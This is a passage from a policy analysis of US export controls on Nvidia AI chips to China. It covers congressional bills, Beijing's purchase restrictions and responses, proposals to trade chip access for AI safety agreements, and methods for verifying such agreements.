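The July letter's signatories also feared that the reversal would weaken export controls in general. They thought it would confuse allies and make other governments doubt American resolve wherever trade and security conflicted. It might also encourage Beijing to ask for more, and the 24 other countries that needed licences for such chips to ask for the same treatment.

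Dutch and Japanese companies make much of the equipment that chip factories need, and Washington has asked both allied governments to restrict sales to China. Those governments will find it harder to justify the lost exports to voters on security grounds if the United States trades its own controls for rare-earth magnets.

The Democrats Krishnamoorthi and Meeks objected partly on legal grounds. Their July 2025 letter, published by the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the CCP, quotes the 2018 act's purposes for export controls, which include restricting goods that would add significantly to another country's military potential and furthering American foreign policy. Tariff relief is not among the purposes they quote. The administration could plausibly reply that securing magnets for American industry is foreign policy, since the wording is broad. The Hill's *Democrats blast Lutnick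 for reversal on China, semiconductors* quoted the Democrats' warning that the decision "sends a dangerous signal that critical guardrails are up for negotiation".

Beijing's later conduct partly supports the critics. It discouraged companies from buying the H20 after Washington allowed its export, and within five months Trump had approved the much stronger H200. When China then hesitated over the H200, McGuire called the hesitation "almost certainly a negotiating tactic", according to Khawam. But a government that wanted to protect Huawei would have done the same, and holding out a second time did not get China any Blackwell chips. By November 2026 Washington was tightening the rules on remote access.

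Refusing to bargain over any export control would also have had a downside. Krishnamoorthi and Meeks objected to using export controls in trade talks. Applied strictly, their principle would have ruled out swapping design software for magnets in mid-2025 and suspending the Affiliates Rule at Busan. The July letter did not mention rare earths or how else the United States might have obtained them.

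### The bills in Congress

After the administration reversed the H20 ban, Moolenaar had to write to Commerce to ask what the licensing policy was, how many chips would go to whom, and what had changed since the ban, according to his letter in the files of the House Select Committee on the CCP. Several bills would give Congress a say before a sale or take some decisions away from the president.

The bills' sponsors want to attach them to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The Senate's version includes three of them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). House and Senate negotiators were still working on the final text in early December 2026.

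| Bill | What it would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Give Congress notice of chip licences for China and time to block them; ban sales of the strongest chips | In the Senate's defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Require location verification for advanced chips, to stop smuggling | In the Senate's defence bill |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to stop supplying China with chipmaking equipment | In the Senate's defence bill |
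| Remote Access Security Act | Stop Chinese companies renting American chips abroad | Outside that group of three, though a revised AI OVERWATCH text has a similar ban |
| GAIN AI Act | Make chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones | Passed the Senate in 2025; dropped from that year's final defence bill |

The GAIN AI Act dealt with the supply problem raised in the July letter. Khawam writes that negotiators removed it after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia. The January 2026 rule kept a weaker form of the idea in its certification on American supply.

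Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) in April, three months after the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a similar bill 42 to 2. The Senate bill would ban sales to China of any data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 21,000 or more, which includes the B300 and the B30A. It would also ban chips first marketed after 1 January 2026 that have a TPP of at least 4,800, with lower limits for dense chips. Nvidia could still apply to sell the H200, but it could not sell China a new chip with the same performance.

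Under the bill, weaker chips would still need a licence and a review by Congress if they exceeded certain limits, including 1,400 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The H20 has almost three times that bandwidth, so the bill would close the gap that Nvidia used when it kept the H20's fast memory.

The bill would require BIS to send two congressional committees the application and the proposed conditions at least 30 days before approving a licence. BIS would have to certify that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support Chinese military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, and that the sale would not harm the American lead in installed computing power. Under the January rule the exporter confirms the end use, but under the bill the government would have to vouch for the buyer, which would be awkward if the buyer is on the Pentagon's list. The bill would also cancel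 existing licences and freeze new ones until two weeks after the administration had sent Congress a strategy for winning the AI race.

Congress could then block a licence by passing a joint resolution, but the president could veto it, so opponents would normally need two-thirds of both chambers. The procedure comes from the law on arms sales. Members have introduced about 300 such resolutions under that law since the 1970s, and none has stopped a sale, according to Khawam. He thinks the informal stage matters more, because the State Department usually holds back an arms sale while a senior committee member objects. BIS might or might not adopt that practice.

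The April text would therefore have stopped Trump from offering Xi Blackwell chips, but he could still have offered H200s if he was willing to defend the sale in public. The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* described the bills as creating "law that a future president could not trade away over dinner", but that is true only of the chips they ban. The revised text that lawmakers circulated in November would make the ban on the most advanced chips permanent and extend it to remote access, according to Lau and colleagues. BIS's own remote-access rule partly overlaps with that text, but a later administration could withdraw it without a vote, and none of these provisions is a safety condition.

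A scandal at Nvidia gave the bills new momentum. In late October the New York Times reported that American intelligence officials regarded Alice Huang, a former executive of the Singapore data-centre company Megaspeed, as a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Jensen Huang. He later admitted an affair with her. China denies that she is a spy, and Megaspeed, which investigators suspected of smuggling Nvidia chips to China, denies wrongdoing. On 1 December Huang conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had reached China, according to The Business Times. The diversion of chips to China supports the case for the Chip Security Act, though the affair is no evidence for or against H200 sales.

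House Speaker Mike Johnson and the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both support adding chip restrictions to the defence bill. Democrats will control both chambers from January, so Republicans have a reason to settle the terms now. Trump has not endorsed the bills, although the White House has contributed language on overseas data centres to AI OVERWATCH. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said Trump would have to sign almost anything in a defence bill because he wants the military spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group on AI security, estimated a chance of up to 65 per cent that at least a couple of the measures would pass.

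### McGuire on safety talks

McGuire led AI policy towards China on President Biden's National Security Council. He accepts that both countries would suffer if a terrorist used an AI model to make a biological weapon, and that preventing this will eventually take cooperation. But he thinks Beijing cares more about catching up. By his estimate China is eight months behind the United States in AI and believes it can close the gap, so it will not accept limits that would keep it behind. He points to the 2024 talks on AI, where Chinese diplomats complained about chip controls, and to China's long resistance to arms control. He argues that an agreement signed now would be impossible to verify and that China would be unlikely to keep it.

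He sees three ways for Washington to change this:

- It could loosen the controls, let China catch up, and hope that Beijing kept its word and did not turn its new capabilities against the United States.
- It could apply "maximum pressure", tightening the controls to widen the American lead.
- It could leave things as they are and wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis to frighten Beijing into cooperating. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreements on crisis communication and nuclear testing within a year of that crisis.

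McGuire recommends putting pressure on Beijing. He estimates that tighter controls could extend the American lead to 18 or 24 months if Washington stopped Chinese companies from buying, renting or smuggling American chips and from using American technology to make their own. AI OVERWATCH, the remote-access bill, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act each address one of these routes. He argues that once Beijing saw the gap growing and feared what American models could do, it would want an agreement that put even modest limits on them. It would also be more likely to comply, because it would fear that superior American AI would detect any cheating.

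In the meantime, McGuire would let the two governments talk only about safety. Washington would say from the start that export controls were not on the agenda, so China could not earn chips by behaving well, as it could under linkage. His list also leaves out selling some chips in return for safety commitments, presumably because he thinks such commitments could not be verified.

### Would pressure work?

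The usual objection, which Huang makes, is that pressure pushes China to do without American technology. In Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a former congressman makes the same argument, citing a law he voted for. In 1998 Congress put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, after reports that American companies might have helped China's rocket programme. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts and advertising that fact. He warns that the same will happen with chips, and says Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

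The figures suggest rapid growth but do not show what caused it. The earlier number exceeds Commerce's forecast of 200,000 for all of 2025, so either that forecast was badly wrong or the two counts measure different things. Beijing was also holding back Nvidia's chips for much of this period, which would have helped Huawei under any American policy. The satellite comparison is loose too, because satellite makers could find other suppliers for the American parts, whereas Chinese chip factories depend on equipment from a few companies in the United States and allied countries. The MATCH Act is meant to preserve that dependence, but it relies on allies agreeing to give up sales.

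Selling American chips to China doesn't seem to greatly slow its effort to replace them with its own, either. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of China's semiconductor industry association, told Chinese state media in January that the country's commitment to its own chips would remain "unwavering" even if it imported Nvidia's, and that the purpose of importing was "to catch up better". If he speaks for Beijing, tighter controls might speed up an effort China would make anyway, but they would also deny it the help of American chips in the meantime.

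Distrust is the harder problem for McGuire, because some of his own evidence weakens his argument. He reports that leading Chinese military strategists blame Soviet concessions in arms control for weakening the Soviet Union. Leaders who believe that are unlikely to make concessions just as they fall further behind. The nuclear history is also mixed. The superpowers agreed on a hotline and a partial test ban in 1963, while the United States was well ahead, but they did not limit their long-range missiles until 1972, after the Soviet Union had built up to rough parity.

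McGuire's plan also depends on the American government accepting limits on its own AI when its lead is greatest. With a wider lead, Washington would gain less from such a deal, and Beijing would be more likely to suspect that the safety talks were meant to keep it behind. According to The Korea Times, the Chinese government already says the three bills in Congress turn trade and technology into weapons.

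Pressure could still reduce some risks without an agreement. With fewer chips, Chinese developers would probably reach dangerous capabilities later, giving governments more time to prepare. But McGuire says AI models double in capability every four months. At that rate, a two-year lead would only delay a Chinese model that could help a terrorist make a weapon, and he offers no safeguard for when it arrives if Beijing still refuses to negotiate.

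## How Beijing sees the chips

Chinese officials want Washington to lift its limits on chip sales, but since the summer of 2025 they have also kept Chinese companies from buying many of the chips that Washington allows. Ministries have explained their position on the US limits in public statements and policy documents. They have said much less about their own limits on purchases, and most of what outsiders know about those comes from anonymous sources in the press.

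### Controls as containment

China's Commerce Ministry responded on 18 July 2025, four days after Nvidia announced that it would get H20 licences. A spokesperson urged the United States to give up its "zero-sum mentality" and said that "suppression and containment lead nowhere", according to the translation in *U.S. greenlighted H20 chips export on its own initiative, China says* (2025), from Pekingnology, a newsletter on Chinese policy. Containment was the American policy of limiting Soviet power in the Cold War. By using the word, Beijing claims that the controls target China's development as a whole, whereas Washington says they target its armed forces.

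The spokesperson also contradicted Commerce Secretary Lutnick, who had said that the H20 was part of the magnets deal. According to the ministry, the two governments agreed in London on which restrictions each would lift, China approved eligible export applications, and the United States "reciprocally" removed its restrictions in early July. The ministry said Washington then announced the H20 sales on its own initiative, which would mean Beijing owed nothing for the chip. Beijing had a motive to deny trading magnets for an ageing product, so its denial isn't conclusive, but it is consistent with the lack of any public American commitment on the H20 before July.

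The ministry also objected to guidance BIS had issued in May warning companies about the use of Huawei's Ascend AI chips, calling it an attempt to "distort fair market competition". In Beijing's view, Washington was offering a weakened American chip while discouraging customers from using the Chinese one.

*The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026), a commentary from the AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai, treats chip sales as another form of containment. It argues that a complete cut-off could speed up the development of foreign substitutes, while limits on the number and performance of chips could keep buyers in "a long-term follower position" at less cost to the United States. Washington can then allocate chips, exchange them and tie them to political alignment.

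The commentary's main evidence is a draft BIS rule that leaked in March 2026. A buyer anywhere who wanted more than 200,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have needed security assurances from its own government, along with investment in American AI. According to the commentary, American officials would inspect foreign data centres, which would become a kind of American "enclave". The draft is a weak guide to policy, because the administration withdrew it within days and a White House official said it did not reflect Trump's views. But some Americans were suspicious too, including Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, who supports strict controls on China but feared that the administration wanted leverage over allies.

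As applied to China, the Fudan argument hardly depends on the draft, because Lutnick had said on television that he wanted Chinese developers addicted to American technology, and David Sacks had said that the United States should sell them lagging chips.

Beijing does not object to export controls in principle. Its rare-earth rules of October 2025 covered foreign-made goods containing tiny amounts of Chinese material. The Commerce Ministry says it lawfully approves applications that meet the criteria, and BIS describes its licensing in much the same way. Chinese officials can argue that they were retaliating, but that argument is about who started the dispute.

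### Equal rights and access

China's Foreign Ministry published its *Global AI Governance Initiative* on 20 October 2023, three days after BIS tightened its chip rules. It calls for every country to have "equal rights to develop and use AI", whatever its size, strength or social system, and opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". It does not name the United States, but the chip controls are the obvious target.

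The complaint about monopoly could apply to American chip sales to China as much as to bans on them. If Nvidia's supporters are right that Chinese developers find it hard to switch away from its software, large sales would strengthen the American market position that the initiative criticises.

The initiative also proposes reducing the dangers of AI by testing systems according to their level of risk, keeping AI under human control and preventing terrorists from misusing it. It asks for help for developing countries and supports United Nations discussions about an international body to govern AI.

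China took that last theme to the UN General Assembly, which in July 2024 adopted a non-binding, Chinese-sponsored resolution on AI capacity building, meaning the training, equipment and institutions a country needs to use the technology. The resolution encourages a fair and non-discriminatory business environment for AI, a phrase Beijing can use against export controls. Both governments could endorse helping poorer countries use AI, and the United States supported the resolution despite this wording.

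Two months later, TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, classified export restrictions as a safety risk. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) warns that certain countries may use them to "maliciously disrupt the global AI supply chain", cutting off chips, software and tools. The framework lists this among AI's "inherent safety risks", along with false output, poisoned training data and planted back doors. The grouping looks less odd in Chinese, where the word *anquan* means both safety and security.

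The classification could complicate McGuire's plan to keep chip controls out of safety talks, because a Chinese official who followed the TC260 framework could reply that access to chips is a safety issue. The framework also covers AI that helps amateurs make biological weapons, and systems that copy themselves or try to seize control from humans, so it isn't just a pretext for bringing up chips.

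China's language had softened by 26 July 2025, when the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) was published at a Shanghai conference. The plan asks countries to "reduce and remove technology barriers" but no longer mentions monopolies or coercive measures. Most of it concerns building things such as data centres, computing power and shared data sets. It encourages leading AI countries to help developing ones by working with them on infrastructure, setting up joint laboratories and creating platforms for countries to recognise each other's safety assessments.

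Beijing had not dropped the earlier demands. Ma Zhaoxu, a deputy foreign minister, told the same conference that the 2023 initiative provided the "blueprint and direction" for global AI governance (*Remarks by H.E. Ma Zhaoxu Deputy Minister of Foreign Affairs*, 2025). A year later, *China's vision for global AI governance* (2026), from Tsinghua CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, credited the initiative with recognising that AI governance should not become a tool of technological containment.

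In its two documents, the Foreign Ministry mostly asks for access on behalf of developing countries, which China expects to supply. The United States could carry out most of the 2025 plan without selling China any H200s. China does not offer in either document to do anything about AI safety in return for chips. If every country has an equal right to develop AI, Beijing has no reason to make concessions for its share.

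### The 2024 talks in Geneva

Chips came up at the two governments' first official talks on AI, in Geneva on 14 May 2024. McGuire, a former Biden official, wrote two years later that Washington had sent leading technical experts to describe the greatest shared risks, and that Beijing had sent "diplomats who complained about U.S. export controls on AI chips".

The Chinese Foreign Ministry confirmed the complaint. Its account of the meeting, translated by Geopolitechs (2024), says that China "expressed a stern stance on the U.S. restrictions and pressure" in AI. But it describes a broader delegation than McGuire does. Yang Tao, a senior diplomat, led the Chinese side, which included officials from the ministries for science and for industry, the state planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. The list doesn't show how much these officials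 knew about AI or whether they spoke. McGuire may be right that the diplomats did the talking, but he is wrong if he means that Beijing sent only diplomats.

*In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China* (Keaten and Chan, 2024) reported that US officials had raised their own concerns about China's misuse of AI. The Chinese account mentions an exchange of views on risks and governance and China's wish for the UN to take the leading role, but no specific agreement.

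It is hard to tell from this whether the chip dispute prevented progress. A first meeting rarely produces an agreement, and the two sides also disagreed about the proper forum. Later that year, with the chip controls still in force, they agreed that humans, not AI, would decide on any use of nuclear weapons, though that promise required neither side to give up much. RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, commented soon after Geneva that talks on AI could never be fully separated from the rest of the relationship, and cited China's remark about restrictions.

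### The summons of Nvidia and the H20

Beijing's first public move against the H20 came on 31 July 2025, 17 days after Nvidia announced that the licences were coming. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet and data security, summoned the company to explain alleged "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the chip. A backdoor is a hidden way into a device that could let an outsider read its data, control it or switch it off.

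According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), the regulator gave two grounds for the summons: American lawmakers had called for exported chips to carry tracking features, and American experts had said the technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was already mature. Neither is evidence that anyone had found a back door in an H20. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors (Tang, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*, 2025). In CTILS's *Experts* (2025), Pan Helin, who sits on an expert committee of China's industry ministry, defended the summons as normal international practice.

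The worry had some basis. Two months earlier, members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification. Verifying a chip's location does not by itself let anyone read its data or turn it off, but a Chinese operator would have to trust the word of a company subject to American law. A feature that would make American officials more willing to allow chip sales therefore makes Chinese officials more reluctant to let companies buy the chips.

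By 12 August, Chinese authorities had spent several weeks sending companies notices that discouraged them from using the H20. Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that the guidance was strongest for government and national security work, whether by state or private companies. The Decoder's *Nvidia's H20 AI chips for China stuck in limbo after Beijing ban* described a tougher directive that forced companies to stop buying over security concerns. Nvidia, which had promised Chinese customers about 700,000 H20s, stopped production, leaving unfinished chips at Amkor, an American chip-packaging company. However firmly the notices were worded, H20 sales had almost ceased by October.

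### Limits on the H200

After Trump approved the H200 for export to China in December 2025, Chinese officials held emergency meetings on whether to allow it in. They asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many they wanted and what they would use them for, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, which relayed a report in The Information. One proposal would have required companies to buy Chinese chips, from suppliers such as Huawei or Cambricon, in a set proportion to their H200 purchases.

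Nvidia told customers that it hoped to deliver 40,000 to 80,000 H200s from stock by mid-February 2026 and would then add production capacity, but Beijing had not approved any purchases, according to Business Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025).

The Information reported in July 2026 that Chinese officials had told companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models, but should prioritize Chinese processors for inference. The approvals might add up to fewer than 200,000 chips. In that case, even if companies bought every approved chip, at least 400,000 of the 600,000 H200s reportedly waiting in Hong Kong by November would have remained at the border.

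Besides the 10,000 or so chips that several large internet companies each obtained, small quantities reached mainland China through intermediaries, according to *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, a Reuters report published by CNA. Its figures came from unnamed sources, and neither the Chinese ministries nor Nvidia commented.

The limits are expensive for Chinese companies. By the end of October 2026, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the unofficial market, roughly three times the price a year earlier. American controls restricted the H200 for the first part of that period, so Beijing is not responsible for the whole shortage, but while the price rose it was blocking chips that Washington had licensed.

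### Why keep the chips out?

Reuters attributed the restrictions to Beijing's reluctance to rely more on American technology. Chinese officials had good reason for this, since Washington had stopped H20 sales within days in April 2025. But a government that feared only another ban would let its companies import as many chips as possible while they could, because a chip already in a Chinese data centre keeps working after a ban. Leaving hundreds of thousands of H200s in Hong Kong makes China more vulnerable to a sudden American reversal.

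The restrictions make better sense as a response to dependence on Nvidia's software. Engineers who build everything on Nvidia's CUDA platform will want its next chip too, as Huang and Sacks hope. To limit this effect, Beijing reportedly lets companies use Nvidia's chips for training, where Chinese alternatives are weakest, but requires them to adapt their software to Chinese chips for running models.

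The same split helps Huawei and other domestic chipmakers by reserving a growing market for them, and the proposal to bundle purchases would have done so more directly. Supporting Huawei does not explain everything, because Chinese chipmakers have had trouble meeting demand, so blocking an H200 brings them little extra business today. They would benefit later, from secure orders and from customers who find and report faults in Huawei's software. Beijing may be accepting a shortage now to have a stronger industry in a few years.

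Security worries probably influenced the guidance on government work, but they are a less convincing reason for limiting commercial purchases. Beijing has let internet companies install tens of thousands of H200s, even though Nvidia designed those too and is still subject to American law. A quota would also do little to protect against back doors, since a hidden switch would be dangerous even in the first 10,000 chips.

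McGuire argues that Beijing was holding out for better terms. This explains its coolness towards the H20 better than its limits on the H200, which lasted almost a year and hurt Chinese companies considerably. Beijing has also publicly demanded the removal of restrictions in general, including those on Huawei's chips, rather than the right to buy a particular Nvidia product. China may have gained some bargaining power from its reluctance, but its wish to build up domestic chips and software explains more of what it did.

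Chinese officials have been vague about their intentions. On 23 November 2026, a reporter asked Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun whether Beijing was in talks to buy the less advanced chips that Trump wanted to sell. According to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*, Guo answered that China had already made its position on export controls clear, without asking for the chips or refusing them.

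### The reply to the remote-access rule

Beijing was much less reserved when BIS restricted the renting of advanced chips abroad in November 2026. The next day, the Commerce Ministry accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security, abusing export controls and interfering in trade between Chinese companies and those of other countries, as Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported. The ministry said China would take countermeasures if the United States insisted on "going its own way". Guo called the rule "economic coercion" and "long-arm jurisdiction", China's usual term for American rules that reach into third countries.

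The threat of countermeasures was new. In June, when BIS confirmed that the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies needed licences, the ministry made most of the same accusations and urged Washington to correct its mistake, according to People's Daily Online's *中国商務部「米国の輸出規制乱用は世界の半導体産業チェーン・サプライチェーンの安定へ打撃」* (2026). The ministry's remarks quoted there did not mention countermeasures.

The November rule also put more computing power at risk. The Institute for Progress had forecast that rented foreign data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, The Straits Times reported. These data centres could offer Blackwell chips, which no Chinese company could legally import. Beijing had been willing to ration the H200 at a pace that suited its industry, but the new rule let Washington decide how much foreign computing power Chinese companies could rent.

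Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days after the ministry's warning. According to NDTV, the Chinese account of the meeting promised more cooperation on AI, and Xi said disagreements should be "managed constructively to prevent conflicts from escalating". The following week China extended its suspension of the ban on exporting gallium and other minerals to the United States, passing up an easy chance to retaliate.

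Chinese scholars explained this restraint in different ways. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, said Beijing recognised that different American agencies had "different practices", which suggests that it did not hold Trump personally responsible for the rule. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University said China was keeping the chip dispute separate from the truce but retained "a re-escalation switch" in case Washington went further. Zhu Feng, dean of international studies at Nanjing University, said the summit would not alter America's choice to compete with China, and that "we need not harbor excessive illusions".

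## Proposals to trade chip access for AI risk reduction

The licences for the H20 and H200 put no limits on how Chinese companies develop AI. Several researchers had proposed offering other governments access to American chips in exchange for limits on AI development. Most of them had in mind countries other than China, or an agreement much larger than a trade truce.

### The strategy of leverage

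*The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) described a "strategy of leverage" as a middle course between keeping AI technology within a small group of allies and selling it as widely as possible. Under this strategy, Washington would negotiate with each country separately and let it buy chips in return for something the United States wanted.

One version would use chip access only to make AI safer. Winter-Levy associates it with Lennart Heim, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI. A government that wanted American chips might have to meet safety conditions, such as reporting AI incidents, opening a national AI safety institute and making its companies follow the commitments of the G7's Hiroshima process. It might also have to meet security conditions, such as protecting model weights from theft, keeping a register of chips and checking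 who uses its data centres. O'Keefe wanted the rules to be "narrowly tailored to prevent global catastrophic risks from frontier AI", and both men would generally exempt small amounts of computing power.

The other version would use chips to obtain almost anything, such as a break with Huawei, a vote at the United Nations, a military base or a smaller trade deficit. The two versions compete because a government can trade access to the same chips only once. If Washington licenses chips to keep rare earths flowing, it can later demand safety tests for them only by threatening to stop the licences, which would put the rare-earth deal at risk. Winter-Levy expected the Trump administration to prefer economic and diplomatic concessions to spreading safety rules, and its dealings with China matched that expectation.

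He also saw practical difficulties. A government might undervalue its chips and trade them for minor concessions, or overvalue them and lose the customer. Bargaining also takes time. Microsoft complained about long waits for licences to equip its partnership with G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, even after G42 had reportedly sold its Chinese investments and removed its Huawei equipment. If Washington sets a quota for each country, the quotas become a public ranking of how much it trusts each one, which one industry source called a "trustometer".

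Winter-Levy endorses none of the strategies he describes. The buyers he discusses are mainly the Gulf states and other countries positioned between the United States and China. He treats China as the rival that might supply them instead, and notes that American bargaining power will shrink as Chinese chip output grows.

### The Secure Chips Agreement

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, worked out a plan in which safety rules decide who may buy chips. He modelled it on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), whose members may not export nuclear material to countries that don't accept safeguards, the inspections and accounting run by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Belfield would create an International AI Agency to set safeguards for AI, and a Secure Chips Agreement to stop members from selling large numbers of the most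 advanced chips to countries that did not meet them. The exchange would work as follows:

1. The countries that control the chip supply chain join. Belfield counts the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, and thinks the agreement needs the active participation of only this small group.
2. Each member regulates its own AI developers. A company would have to notify its government before training a model with more than about 10²⁶ calculations (floating-point operations, or FLOP), assess the risks, protect the weights, report large data centres and share the results of safety tests. Governments might later have to approve a training run or a release.
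3. The agency checks that each country's rules meet the common safeguards.
4. Countries that pass may buy the newest chips in large numbers. The rest may not, but members can reassess them if they come into compliance.

Belfield would reach this point in phases. Manufacturers would first give each chip an identification number and report its movements to a registry, which could start with only six companies, among them Nvidia, TSMC and the large American cloud providers. Auditors would then trace each chip from owner to owner, so that the last recorded owner is accountable if it goes missing. The third phase would add security features to the chips. Access would depend on a country's AI rules only in the fourth phase, so the first three amount to better enforcement of the existing controls.

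The nuclear comparison is strongest for supply. Each controlled nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in the chip supply chain depend on one company. The agreement would also not affect ordinary electronics, since it covers only about one in 400,000 chips.

The comparison with nuclear safeguards is weaker when it comes to monitoring use. IAEA inspectors can measure how far a plant has enriched its uranium, and weapons need much more enrichment than power stations do. The same H200 can train a shopping assistant or a model that helps design a pathogen, so inspectors would need to know what it had been used for. Belfield also argues that countries cannot stockpile chips for long, because new generations make them obsolete within years or even months. But most of the largest known clusters still ran mainly on Hopper chips in December 2025, according to Khan and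 colleagues, so a country could probably buy a large stock, leave the agreement and continue training for some time.

The comparison with the NPT fits China badly, because the treaty asked most of its members to forgo weapons they did not have, whereas China already has leading AI developers and makes its own chips. Belfield expects the agency to consist of American allies, partly because China objects to the chip controls and partly because the allies fear espionage. He answers the objection that his agreement would antagonise China by arguing that the controls already shut it out, while the agreement would at least offer a way back in. This argument is weaker now than it was in 2024, because Chinese companies have been able to get H200s without any safety commitment since January 2026, so Beijing would gain less by making one.

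### The MIRI draft treaty

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think that AI much smarter than people could cause human extinction, published a draft treaty titled *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025). Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades.

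Members would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either country's inspectors could refuse. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be kept in a declared facility open to inspection. Each country would list these chips within 120 days and update the list at least every 90 days. The draft also restricts research into better training methods, because these let developers reach the same ability with less computing power.

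The 16-chip limit is based on the training limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, the banned level. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, so the 10,000 H200s that several Chinese internet companies each reportedly received could reach the banned level in a little over a day.

Chips figure in this plan mainly as something for inspectors to monitor. The United States and China would accept the same limits, and each would gain assurance that the other was not secretly building superintelligence, so Washington would not offer China chips in return. Access to chips plays a smaller part, as an inducement for other countries to join. The draft presumes approval for chip sales between members and denial for sales to outsiders, and it mentions access to AI infrastructure as a possible benefit of membership. As a member,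 China could probably buy chips that Washington now refuses to license, but it would have to put them in monitored data centres. Sales of chipmaking equipment would not be presumed approved, because a country that left the treaty could keep using a factory for many years.

Scher and colleagues concede that their plan would give up the American lead in AI and that neither government was ready to accept it. They suggest starting with joint declarations, then moving on to confidential reports about powerful systems and advance notice of large training runs. They do not propose offering chip sales in exchange at any stage.

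### When to offer the chips

People who want an AI agreement with China disagree about what to do with the chips before there is one. Belfield would tighten the controls so that access could be offered as an incentive later. The usual argument for this is that Beijing will accept limits only if it expects to lose an unrestricted race, and that with plenty of chips it could compete instead. McGuire's case for pressure has the same basis. On this view, chips are like weapons in arms control, which each side gives up under the treaty and not before it. Another argument for keeping the controls is that they have already done their diplomatic damage, and lifting them would not restore all the lost trust.

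Keeping chips concentrated also makes an agreement easier to check. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that export controls reduce the number of governments that would have to cooperate with monitoring. Inspectors will later have to find any chips sold before a registry exists.

Those who favour an early offer answer that the United States already has plenty of bargaining power, but that an agreement also needs trust. Neither Biden nor Trump offered to slow American AI development in return for Chinese limits, so Beijing has little reason to see the controls as a step towards a deal. Lifting some of them might change its view, even if suspicion remained. Relations have recovered from worse, with the United States granting China permanent normal trade relations in 2000 after the two countries' troops fought each other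 in Korea in the early 1950s. Waiting would also weaken the American offer if Winter-Levy is right that Chinese production will erode the value of American chips.

The argument about trust is sound, but chip exports are a poor way to act on it. A president can restore a suspended tariff if the gesture achieves nothing, but can't take back chips that have already been shipped. China also has to see the concession as a gesture of goodwill, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick undermined that impression when Washington loosened its chip controls in July 2025 by talking about getting Chinese developers addicted to American technology.

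### What could be checked

If chip access depends on a promise, the seller needs to know whether the buyer kept it. The table lists the main methods for checking, with estimates of their readiness from work published between late 2024 and late 2025.

| Method | What it can show | Main weakness | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who should have each chip, and where | Smuggled and unreported chips | Needs no new technology |
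| Delay-based location verification | That a chip is near a known server | Stolen keys, disconnected chips | Existing chips had the basic functions, but the server network was missing in 2025 |
| Physical inspection | That declared chips are present | Undeclared sites | Possible at once, if the host government agrees |
| Workload checks | Whether chips took part in a large training run | Training spread over many sites, more efficient methods | Mostly still research |
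| Model tests | Whether a model showed a particular dangerous ability | Tests miss abilities, or measure them badly | In use, but unreliable |

Delay-based location verification uses the travel time of messages to check how far a chip is from a server in a known place. The server sends the chip a question that the chip can answer only with a secret key stored inside it. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds is at most 200 kilometres away. The operator can make the chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but cannot speed up the reply to make it seem nearer.

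To fake a position near the server, someone would have to extract the chip's key and use it on a machine there. According to rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, written by Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, doing this for thousands of chips might be feasible only for a hostile state with physical access to them. Taking a chip offline is much easier, but its failure to respond would alert investigators.

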